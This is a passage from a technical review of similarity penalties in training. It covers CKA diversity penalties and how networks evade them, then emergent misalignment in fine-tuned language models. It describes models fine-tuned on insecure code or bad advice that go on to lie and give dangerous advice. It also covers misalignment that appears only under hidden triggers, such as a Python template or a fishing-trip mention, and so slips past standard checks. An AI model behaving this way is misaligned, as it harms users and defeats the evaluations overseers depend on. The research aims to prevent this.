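In networks of the first type, Braun and colleagues could arrange the hidden representations of a set of items into the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. Two networks that fit the same data have a CKA of 1 if both are of the third type or both are of the fourth. But a network of the third type and one of the fourth can have different representations even if they compute the same function. So in these linear networks, similarity is a reliable guide to function only if both networks are of the same minimal type.

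This is a problem for diversity penalties because, if ordinary training with weight decay leads to something like the fourth type, a CKA penalty can succeed only by pushing the new network out of that type. Padding can move the network out without changing the function it computes.

The analysis also bears on whether similarity can predict generalisation. Braun and colleagues found that requiring a solution to do as well as possible on a second dataset doesn't further constrain the hidden representations of the training data. In this setting, those representations therefore give no information about performance on that dataset.

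Random changes to the weights, by contrast, do the least harm to networks of the third type. In the cow example, if each final-layer weight receives noise with variance σ², the expected squared error on a picture rises by σ² for the reference but by 10σ² for the padded copy, because the noise also makes the copy's output depend on the pose. A penalised network that is unusually sensitive to weight noise may therefore be padded.

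Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They reshaped its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted class for any training image. In another test, they padded a network with units that had no outgoing weights. Its test error stayed the same, but when they added noise to the weights, the padded network's error rose faster than the original's.

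A score that ignores all invertible linear maps would not solve the problem. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied a class of models that includes standard classifiers and language models. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their representations are varied enough, then an invertible linear map connects their last hidden layers. But two models can give almost the same probabilities even when no such map connects those layers, even approximately.

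In the proof, each class has its own direction in the last layer, and the inputs of that class cluster around it. A second model uses the same directions but assigns them to different classes. As the output weights grow, both models assign nearly all the probability to the same answers. The difference between their predictions shrinks towards zero, but their clusters stay in different arrangements. Nielsen and colleagues also found substantially different representations in CIFAR-10 networks that performed about equally well.

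### Raising and lowering CKA on purpose

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, tested how far CKA can move while a network's behaviour stays the same. They first proved a result about moving some inputs' representations a long way in one direction. If a single input of average size moves far enough, the CKA between the old and new tables approaches

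√D / (n − 1)

where n is the number of inputs and D is the effective number of directions in which the representation varies. With 256 inputs and a D of 25, that is 0.02, even though 255 of the inputs haven't moved. The next layer can ignore the movement completely if its weights are at right angles to it.

They then took a trained network's last-hidden-layer representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and shifted some of them without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted versions fell to about zero, but the same linear classifier could still label both with over 90% accuracy.

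Davari and colleagues also trained a network to change the CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.4% when they minimised the similarity between all the layers, and to 85.5% when they maximised it. They also made a chart of the similarities between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy never below 85.3%. In the network with maximised similarity, the representations of a group of images from one class had moved far away from the rest. Although the loss didn't specify this method, it is the kind of shift the theorem describes.

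These experiments compared layers within one network and explicitly rewarded it for keeping its old outputs. They show that a network can easily evade the penalty, but not that a network trained from scratch with a diversity penalty will do so.

Matching penalties have the opposite weakness, since a network can score close to 1 without learning everything the reference represents. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started from random numbers and adjusted them to resemble recordings from monkeys' brains. For one set of recordings, the numbers reached a CKA near 1, but a decoder was still less accurate with them than with the real recordings at telling which of two tasks the monkey was doing.

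This happens because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance. Suppose a reference represents both the animal and the background, but the background three times as strongly. The background then has nine times the variance and 81 times the influence on CKA. Measured on all four kinds of cow and camel picture, a new network that represents only the background has a CKA of 0.99 with this reference. The matching penalty is therefore almost zero, even though the new network doesn't represent the animal, which is the useful feature.

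### Yunis's language models

A diversity penalty based on CKA improved Yunis's image networks, so Yunis tried it on language models. Each ensemble had six small Transformers trained on BabiStories, a collection of stories in simple language. Yunis tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, which shares much of the vocabulary but covers very different topics. A language model can predict any text, so Yunis needed no linear probe. Yunis averaged the six models' probabilities and measured cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the correct next token (a word or part of a word), where lower is better.

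| Ensemble | Cross-entropy on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Random ensemble | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| CKA penalty, whole sequences compared | 7.69 ± 0.03 |
| Only the most similar layers penalised | 7.71 ± 0.02 |
| Activations averaged over each sequence | 7.72 ± 0.03 |
| Individual tokens compared | 7.69 ± 0.01 |
| Activations randomly projected to fewer dimensions | 7.71 ± 0.05 |

No version beat the random ensemble. Yunis tuned λ from 0.1 to 30, where training diverged, and tried the penalty on different types and groups of layers. The table reports the best settings, which should favour the penalty, so the failure is fairly convincing for this task. However, the task was very hard. A cross-entropy of 7.68 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2,200, so all the ensembles predicted Wikipedia poorly.

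Each variant tested a possible explanation. Penalising only the most similar layers was meant to stop a model from learning the same features at a different depth. Comparing whole sequences turns each one into an extremely long row of activations, and a model might lower the score by rearranging information among the tokens. Such long rows also inflate uncorrected CKA, so two unrelated tables would score above 0.99. But when Yunis compared individual tokens, each batch had 16,384 rows, and the same approximation gives unrelated tables a score below 0.05. The penalty still didn't help, so inflated scores can't be the whole explanation.

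Yunis then compared the models' *task gradients*, which show how the prediction loss alone would change if a layer's activations changed. In the image networks, the penalty had lowered the CKA between both representations and gradients. In the language models, it had lowered the CKA between representations but left the CKA between gradients as high as in a random ensemble. Yunis concluded that the language models had satisfied the penalty without changing their predictions much, and suggested that this was because language modelling needs most of a network's capacity, whereas sorting images into ten classes leaves plenty spare.

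This diagnosis is plausible, but similar gradients are weaker evidence for it than they seem. When a model gives the correct token a low probability, its gradient mostly pushes towards that token. Any two models that predict the text poorly will therefore have gradients that group inputs by the correct token, even if the models use different features. Language models are often uncertain about the next token, while the image networks could fit their ten classes almost perfectly, so the difference in task difficulty could explain some of the contrast.

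Yunis also tried methods that act on outputs, which hidden padding does not affect. One group of methods rewarded a new model for giving different probabilities from an earlier one. A second gave more weight to tokens that an earlier model had predicted badly, and a third to tokens for which its predictions had been uncertain.

| Method | Cross-entropy on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Random ensemble | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
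| Different probabilities (Jensen–Shannon divergence) | 7.69 ± 0.02 |
| Different probabilities (squared difference) | 7.69 ± 0.01 |
| Different probability for the correct token only | 7.66 ± 0.02 |
| More weight on badly predicted tokens | 7.66 ± 0.01 |
| Same, worst tokens only | 7.65 ± 0.02 |
| More weight on uncertain tokens | 7.65 ± 0.03 |
| Same, most uncertain tokens only | 7.65 ± 0.02 |

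Yunis found no significant difference from the random ensemble. The lowest figure, 7.65, is again the best of many settings. Yunis also reports 7.65 in one comparison and 7.68 in another for what appears to be the same equally weighted ensemble, so a gap of 0.03 shouldn't count for much. Weighting the members by how uncertain they were, or by how far they were from the average prediction, didn't help either.

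These results make it less likely that evasion was the only obstacle. If the language models could have learned useful new features and the CKA penalty had merely failed to make them do so, a penalty on outputs might have worked better. Another difficulty, Yunis suggests, is that the penalty rewards a model for disagreeing with the ensemble whether the model has found something new or is wrong.

### Learner collusion

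Output penalties have their own form of evasion when networks train together, the learner collusion that Jeffares and colleagues identified. For squared error, the ensemble's loss is

ensemble loss = average loss of the members − diversity

where diversity is the variance of their predictions. Training on the ensemble's loss therefore rewards diversity automatically. To vary the size of this reward, Jeffares and colleagues multiplied the diversity term by a number β, so that β = 0 trains the members independently and β = 1 trains them jointly.

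Suppose the right answer is 10 and two networks predict 10 + a and 10 − a. Their average loss and their diversity are both a², so the training loss is (1 − β)a². If β is below 1, minimising the loss brings the predictions together. If β is 1, the loss is zero for any a, so it doesn't limit how far apart the predictions can get. If β is above 1, the loss falls without limit as the predictions separate.

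Jeffares and colleagues checked for this on four datasets of numerical predictions. As β approached 1, diversity rose sharply, often to well above the ensemble's own error. They then subtracted each member's constant offset from the group, which leaves the average prediction unchanged. In the example, this turns predictions of 15 and 5 back into 10 and 10. The correction typically removed about half the diversity of the jointly trained ensembles. They also removed some members at random. Error rose steeply in the ensembles with β near 1, because the remaining members' errors no longer cancelled, but hardly changed in the others.

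Freezing the earlier networks prevents this kind of cooperation, but the new network can still pad its own representation.

### Checks that expose evasion

CKA can be informative when it isn't part of the training loss. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that when researchers perturbed fine-tuned networks and ensembled them with the originals, lower CKA between the two went with larger gains from ensembling, except for Vision Transformers on CIFAR-100. Once a similarity score is part of the loss, a low value shows only that training reduced the penalty, so evidence that the network computes something different has to come from another measurement.

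**Error overlap** is the easiest check to run. If a penalty has changed how a network classifies, its mistakes should overlap less with the earlier network's, at similar accuracy. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) argues that choosing language models with low CKA for an ensemble does little to make their errors independent, and reports that models' representations were most alike on the problems they got wrong. An image study, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), found that representations were more similar by several measures, including CKA, on images where the networks disagreed than on images where they agreed. So even without a penalty, internal similarity is a poor substitute for comparing predictions. The comparison needs inputs on which the candidate features conflict.

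**Swapping one feature at a time** directly tests which feature a network uses. Replacing the grass behind a cow with sand changes the padded copy's answer, but making the cow lie down doesn't. Yunis used this test on MNIST-CIFAR, where half an image is easy to swap. The test requires someone to name the feature and change it without changing anything else.

**Gradient similarity** doesn't require anyone to name a feature. In the padding example, the representations have a CKA of 0.11, but the task gradients have a CKA of 1, because the final layer ignores the pose. As explained above, two networks that use different features can also have similar task gradients, so it is better to compare gradients of the predicted class's score with respect to the input. Like the gradients in Teney and colleagues' penalty, these differ between the animal and background networks even on the training pictures.

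Stitching can reveal padding, because the connecting layer can discard it. If the new network's early layers work with the old network's late layers, the old information may still be there, but a successful stitch doesn't prove it. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched together networks with very different biases, and even fed clustered random noise successfully into the later layers of image classifiers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes a stricter test, using generated inputs that one network represents the same way as the originals. For example, a network trained to recognise backgrounds could represent a camel on grass the same way as a cow on grass. A second background network would also treat the two pictures alike, but a network trained to recognise animals wouldn't.

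**A second similarity measure** helps if it can detect similarity that the one in the loss misses. When Yunis stopped image networks from reusing earlier weight directions, the networks were still about as similar by CKA as those in a random ensemble. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in ensembles of small two-layer classifiers on a shared network. Making the classifiers' weights orthogonal left 1 − CKA at 0.015, while penalising correlations between their activations raised it to 0.520.

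Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, including *Procrustes* distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Cloos and colleagues found that a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA on the recordings they tested, but not the reverse. The table applies three measures to the two earlier examples of evasion, with Procrustes on Cloos and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1.

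| Measure | Padded copy of the reference | Copy that lacks the animal feature |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Share of the reference that the new network explains | 1 | 0.9 |

Procrustes similarity is more sensitive to the missing feature, but padding lowers it almost as much as it lowers CKA. Explained variance identifies the padded copy correctly but is less sensitive to the missing feature. A linear probe would reveal the missing feature, because on all four kinds of picture it could identify the animal from the reference's activations but could only guess from the incomplete copy's.

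## Penalising changes in representation when fine-tuning language models

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The model from before fine-tuning, called the *base model*, is a ready candidate for the reference, whereas training a network from scratch to match a reference requires finding a good one first. The base model has usually learned from much more varied data than the fine-tuning set, so it is less likely to rely on the shortcuts in that set. A penalty for departing from the base model is meant to let the model learn the new task while keeping the rest of its behaviour.

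### Holding a recommender to its starting point

Bansal, Sharma and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Text-Matching Recommendation Systems*, on models that recommend products or forum questions by matching short texts. Such a model is an encoder f that turns a text X into a vector f(X), scaled to length 1. Two texts match if the dot product of their vectors is high.

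Fine-tuning on Amazon product titles nearly doubled the precision of the top recommendation for product categories seen in training, but made the model worse than the base model on five categories left out of training. Some of the errors came from fragments of words. The fine-tuned model weighted "rowe" so heavily that it matched a spoke wrench made by Rowe with a cleaning kit for Rowenta irons.

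Bansal and colleagues tried two penalties. In the formulas, f₀ is the base encoder and X* is X with some of its words masked:

output penalty = ||f(X) − f₀(X)||²

importance penalty = [f(X)·f(X*) − f₀(X)·f₀(X*)]²

An encoder's output is itself a representation, so the first formula is both an output penalty and a representation penalty. The second is looser because, like CKA, it compares how similar two inputs' representations are in each model. Rotating all the new model's representations would therefore not change the penalty.

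The table gives precision for the Amazon tests. For the forum tests, the models were trained on a forum about the Ubuntu operating system, and the table gives their score out of 100 for detecting matching questions with few false alarms.

| Model | Amazon, familiar categories | Amazon, new categories | Other technical forum, weak base | Other technical forum, strong base | General forum, strong base |
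|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.0 | 30.6 | 48.5 | 80.7 | 18.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.7 | 28.3 | 72.7 | 75.3 | 14.1 |
| Output penalty | 37.7 | 31.2 | 66.3 | 84.1 | 17.2 |
| Importance penalty | 38.8 | 29.5 | 78.9 | 82.9 | 16.1 |

With a strong base model, the output penalty gave the best fine-tuned model in all three tests on unfamiliar data, although on the general forum the base model did even better without fine-tuning. With a weak base model, the output penalty did worse than ordinary fine-tuning because it held the encoder to poor representations. Bansal and colleagues consider it too strong a regulariser because a large enough weight stops the encoder from learning anything new.

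### When the solution that generalises is the unwanted one

The recommender learned lessons that didn't carry over to new data, but language models can apply what they learn in fine-tuning too broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). This is called *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in many unrelated settings.

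The effect also depends on how the code is presented. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. Without that framing, misbehaviour appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48.

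Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice. The model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. Both solutions fit the training data, and testing on held-out medical questions wouldn't distinguish them. The broad solution generalises better, in the sense that it carries the training behaviour over to very different inputs, but it is less desirable. A regulariser that reliably favoured the most general solution would therefore make emergent misalignment worse.

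Ordinary training already seems to favour broad misalignment over narrow. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue that the broad solution is easier to reach because it needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable, as Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) report in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. If so, penalising the size of the weight change could also favour the broad solution. Soligo and colleagues suppressed it by penalising changes in the model's outputs, but it came back after a little more training without the penalty. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule would be enough, but none of the 29 schedules tried on one model and dataset gave better broad alignment at the same or lower training loss.

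The base model's representations help to predict which other prompts fine-tuning will affect. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 prompts that a model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the base model's representation of each prompt was from the average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models tended to give more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the base models' answers.

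The correlation of −0.73 is probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues report the best layer for each model and average the prompts in groups of up to 20. For three of the four datasets, prompts close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which could make harmful answers easier to give. That tendency didn't hold for insecure code, where the correlation was still strong. This measure compares inputs within one network, whereas the similarity scores in earlier experiments compared different networks. It predicts how what a model learns from particular training data will generalise, including when that generalisation is unwanted.

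How well the base model has learned a task may also matter. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread less across domains for tasks that the aligned model had learned less well. This may be because well-learned tasks use computations that many domains share.

### Features, outputs or safe data

Kaczér and colleagues compared ways to stop the spread during training. They wanted a method that a company could apply to its customers' fine-tuning jobs, so it had to prevent broad misalignment without stopping the model from learning what the customer's data taught, even when that was narrowly bad advice. Three of the methods were:

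- **Feature penalty:** task loss + λ||h − h₀||², where h and h₀ join together the new and base models' activations at every fifth layer and every token.
- **Output penalty:** task loss + λ × KL, where KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two models' probabilities for the next token. It is zero when the probabilities are identical.
- **Safe data:** ordinary task loss, with harmless question-and-answer examples mixed into the training data.

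Both penalties use the fine-tuning data as inputs. For the third method, Kaczér and colleagues also tried scoring each safe example by how much less likely its answer was under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one. They then used the highest-scoring examples, excluding refusals.

They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The first three columns below show averages over those four datasets. The last column is from a separate, harmless task, arithmetic with the meanings of + and × swapped.

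| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained domain | Swapped arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.0% |
| Feature penalty, λ = 1 | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% |
| Output penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| 5% random safe data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 28.5% |
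| 5% selected safe data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 36.1% |

The feature penalty had almost no effect. The output penalty removed most of the broad misalignment, but it also removed about half of what the model learned from the narrow training and prevented it from learning the new arithmetic. Selected safe data gave the best overall results. The figures come from single training runs, so small differences between methods don't mean much.

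A simplified calculation shows why the output penalty can block learning. Suppose there is one correct token, to which the base model gives probability q and the new model gives p. Lumping all the other tokens together, the loss is

−log p + λ[p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

With λ = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the loss is lowest at p ≈ 0.996, so the model learns the token almost perfectly. If q is one in a million, the loss is lowest at p ≈ 0.69, and an answer that needs several such tokens will usually be wrong. The penalty therefore interferes most with learning answers to which the base model gives the lowest probability, such as 4 + 2 = 8.

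The output penalty did less harm on less artificial tasks. On questions in Faroese, which makes up very little of models' training data, it scored 44.6%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. In a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, it lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%. The results also depend heavily on the penalty's weight, λ. For medical advice, raising λ from 0.03 to 0.3 reduced broad misalignment from 10.3% to zero, but also reduced bad medical advice from 52.5% to 6.6%.

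The failure of the feature penalty is harder to interpret. Kaczér and colleagues tested it only on the smaller of their two main models, with weights from 0.01 to 1, and saw almost no difference between the weights. But the penalty didn't interfere with the narrow lesson or the arithmetic either, which suggests that it may have been too weak to constrain the model. Larger weights would show whether it can separate the two solutions.

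### Safe data can hide the problem

The good results for safe data should be checked with a test that Dubiński and colleagues devised. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. They then asked the same questions but told the models to write their answers inside a Python template, as in the code examples. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%.

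In another test, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were ordinary recipes for other dishes. After this training, 8.7% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but none were when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations didn't remove this kind of hidden misalignment from models trained on insecure code.

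The models had apparently learned from the mixture when to misbehave. In the cow example, adding harmless data is like adding pictures in which the shortcut fails, but the network could still learn to use the shortcut on any picture that looked like the original training set. Kaczér and colleagues asked their eight general questions in three formats and pooled the results, so their averages don't show whether the remaining misalignment was concentrated in one format.

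In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods and also found that mixing in examples of aligned behaviour wasn't enough. An output penalty computed on those examples beat more sophisticated methods. The choice of inputs may explain part of the difference, because a penalty on medical questions opposes what the model is supposed to learn, while a penalty on general questions applies where the model shouldn't change. The paper still found a consistent trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned.

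Measurement problems also make these studies hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that using different judges or thresholds to score the same answers substantially changes misalignment rates. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but that this was largely an artefact of response lengths in the training data.

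### Limiting total change or anchoring particular inputs

A small total change in a model's representations can still change its behaviour substantially. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Safety Anchor* for *harmful fine-tuning*, where someone deliberately trains a model to comply with dangerous requests. They trained models on harmful examples while tightly limiting how far the representations could drift from the base model's. Harmful answers became much more common while the total drift stayed nearly constant. Limiting the distance between the fine-tuned and base models' weights also failed to prevent this, as the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73% while the distance stayed at about 0.9.

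Their alternative is also a matching penalty in feature space, but it applies to only a few inputs and one layer:

task loss + λ × average of ||h(x) − h₀(x)||² over the anchor prompts

Here h is the final hidden state, from which the model computes its next token, and the anchors are risky requests that the base model refuses. With eight anchors and λ = 50, harmful answers fell from 70.7% to 5.7% on average over four tasks, while task performance stayed almost the same (78.2%, compared with 78.1%). A defence that limited drift in a more general way left harmful answers at 62.5%.

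This good result for a feature penalty suggests that Kaczér and colleagues' negative result may not apply to all of them. But Lu and colleagues knew in advance that the model should keep refusing dangerous requests. Someone trying to prevent emergent misalignment doesn't know which of thousands of ordinary questions the model will answer badly, so the choice of anchor prompts is less obvious.

Other 2026 methods narrow the constraint in different ways. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) penalises movement along a single safety-related direction in the base model's representations, to address the loss of safety that can follow fine-tuning on harmless mathematics and code. Wang and Ouyang (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, apply an output penalty only to the tokens that matter for safety and leave the others largely free to change. *Preventing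 Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) constrains both weights and activations, arguing that constraining either alone is insufficient.

### Do misaligned models share a direction?

A narrow constraint needs a specific target, and Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) seemed to find one. They averaged a misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers and over its aligned answers, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Removing this direction from the activations reduced misalignment. Models fine-tuned on different datasets had converged on very similar directions for this unwanted solution, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

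Nadaf also found that three models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice had changed in similar directions. The similarity between the changes was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

All three of those datasets consist of advice, however, and Li and colleagues found that the directions no longer agree when the format differs. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. The version of this model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the medical-advice direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Changing only the format of the training data, for example from advice to code, also reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average.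 Someone who wants to block a direction therefore can't assume that one found with a different dataset will work.

### Blocking directions instead of matching a reference

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't compare the model with a reference at all. A researcher uses interpretability tools to find directions in the activations that represent an unwanted concept, then removes them throughout fine-tuning. If the columns of V are these directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1, each activation h becomes

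h − VV'h

The model can't use the concept to lower its training loss, so it has to fit the data another way. After training, the researcher stops removing the directions. Yunis's MNIST-CIFAR method used a similar projection, but its directions came from earlier networks' weights, so nobody had to interpret them.

Nadaf tested the same kind of operation on a 14-billion-parameter model. To find the directions, Nadaf had the base model read identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its activations differed. Removing these directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding Nadaf's directions to the base model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

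This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but the model also stopped giving the bad advice that the data taught. Nadaf's score for how well the model had learned this narrow lesson fell from 0.90 to zero. Some of that fall results from how the score is calculated, since it partly depends on the same alignment ratings. Even so, the experiment doesn't show that removing directions can separate the narrow solution from the broad one.

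The results also depend on how the intervention is done. Blocking weight updates along the same directions had no effect (26.6%, compared with 26.7%). Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which pushing activations away from such a direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Training probably compensated for the push by moving the weights towards the unwanted trait. Adding the direction during training has the opposite effect for the same reason, because the weights no longer need to supply it. Kaczér and colleagues reduced broad misalignment by 96.6% on average by adding an "evil" direction. But in the mathematics test this method severely impaired learning, with accuracy between 38% and 66%.

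Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, combine the two approaches by choosing specific features and then penalising changes in them relative to the base model. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that describes a layer's activations with a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. The method works like this:

1. Fine-tune a model until it is misaligned, and list the features whose average activation has changed most.
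2. Keep the features that make the base model misbehave when pushed one way and make the misaligned model behave better when pushed the other way.
3. Rank these by how much they change behaviour without making the answers incoherent, and choose the top 20.
4. Fine-tune the base model again, adding a penalty of max(0, z − z₀)² for each chosen feature that rises with misalignment, where z and z₀ are its activations in the new and base models. For features that fall with misalignment, swap z and z₀.

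If a feature's activation is 2 in the base model and 5 in the fine-tuned model, the penalty is 9. If the activation falls to 1, there is no penalty. The penalty therefore restricts only the change linked to misalignment.

On an eight-billion-parameter model, penalising features found with bad financial advice also reduced broad misalignment from six other kinds of training data. On average, broad misalignment fell by 93%, the narrow lesson weakened by about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random features had much less effect or none. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that, for the same reduction in misalignment, their method kept more of the narrow lesson than an output penalty did. A feature-space penalty can therefore favour the narrow solution if it targets the right features, but finding them requires training a misaligned model first.

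That result is for one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. The diversity penalty on Yunis's language models may have failed in a similar way, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced how it happened in theirs. The penalty acted on layer 20, so later layers might have learned to compensate for it. But misalignment still returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers. It disappeared when they replaced the fine-tuned model's layer 20 activations with the base model's during generation. The signal must therefore have passed through layer 20 in features that the penalty didn't cover. A second search found some of these features, and penalising them along with the original set kept misalignment lower during the longer training.

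## Testing for a real gain out of distribution

The gains described so far range from 0.19 percentage points on ordinary test photographs to tens of points on datasets built around a single shortcut. The experiments also differ in what they measured, how researchers chose the settings, and what they compared the new method with. A fair test of whether a similarity penalty helps out of distribution would take five steps, in this order:

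| Step | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the shifted test data and the measure before training | A lucky result on one of many test sets is a general improvement |
| 2. Choose λ, the layers and all other settings without the test data, and tune the baseline equally carefully | Better tuning is a better method |
| 3. Compare networks with equal computing budgets and similar in-distribution accuracy | A bigger or generally better classifier is one that copes specially well with the shift |
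| 4. Repeat the whole comparison with several seeds | A chance difference between two runs is an effect of the penalty |
| 5. Report single networks and ensembles separately | The benefit of combining networks is a benefit to each network |

### Accuracy, probing and detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy measures how often a trained network labels shifted images correctly. Linear probing measures how well a new linear classifier can label images using the network's representations. OOD detection tests whether the network's confidence is lower on images that belong to none of its classes.

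The table shows how much these measures can diverge for three imaginary networks trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. The probe learns to identify the animal from labelled pictures of all four combinations of animal and background. The detection test uses pictures of fish in the sea, and guessing scores 50.

| Network | Accuracy on cows on sand, camels on grass | Probe accuracy | Detection score |
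|---|---|---|---|
| Represents only the background, and is unsure unless it is grass or sand | 0% | 50% | 100 |
| Represents the animal and the background, but answers "camel" if there is sand and "cow" otherwise | 0% | 100% | 50 |
| Represents only the animal, and answers "camel" if it has a hump and "cow" otherwise | 100% | 100% | 50 |

The second network has learned the useful feature but doesn't use it. Something similar happens in real networks. *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (Yang, Zhang and Bottou, 2025) cites an experiment on a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the shortcut had a 99% correlation with the label. Retraining only the last layer on data without that correlation gave 81% accuracy, compared with 90% for a network trained on such data from the start. So the representation already contained most, but not all, of what the classifier needed.

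Yunis's gain from a CKA penalty on image networks was in linear probing, so it needn't carry over to the other two measures.

### Choosing the test and the settings

A penalty that has no effect can still seem to help if a researcher tries it on enough shifted test sets. If each of ten test sets has an independent 5% chance of showing a "significant" gain by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Naming the main test set in advance removes this problem. The shift should also fit the claim. For example, blurred photographs of cows on grass can't test a penalty meant to stop a network from using shortcuts such as the grass.

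Settings are harder, because the researcher needs some data to choose them with. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, used a sensible arrangement for Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset, which has images from five hospitals. They trained on three hospitals and tested on the fifth. They chose the settings either on the three training hospitals or on the fourth, so the fifth played no part in either case. (Choosing with the test hospital's labels would give an upper limit, like the oracle selection in Benoit and colleagues' experiments.)

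Choosing the settings using only in-distribution data is safe, but it can pick the wrong ones. Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 with and without weight decay on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then used a linear probe to test its features on the other dataset.

| Training data | Test | No weight decay | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Probe on CIFAR-100 | 49.7% | 29.2% |
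| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 70.4% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Probe on CIFAR-10 | 78.9% | 75.9% |

Choosing the weight decay by accuracy on CIFAR-10 would gain 3.5 points there but lose 20 on the probe, so a researcher who follows step 2 strictly could miss a real benefit. A separate validation shift, like the fourth hospital, is a reasonable compromise, but it helps only if the settings that work for one shift also work for the other.

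Tuning an ensemble takes more work than tuning one network. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that a grid search has to train a whole ensemble for every combination of settings. The validation examples must also be ones that no member trained on. Giving each member its own held-out data would use the data more fully, but it would leave no examples for testing the complete ensemble. Researchers may therefore be tempted to reuse settings tuned for single networks in the random ensemble while searching widely for the penalised one, which would give the penalty an unfair advantage.

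### Several small networks or one large one

A test of a diversity penalty needs at least three baselines: a single ordinary network, a random ensemble, and one larger network. The random ensemble shows how much of any gain comes from combining networks, and the last baseline shows whether the same computing budget would help more if used to train one larger network.

Zhang and Bottou compared all three without a diversity penalty. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet, then tested the representations with linear probes on CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs sorted by species.

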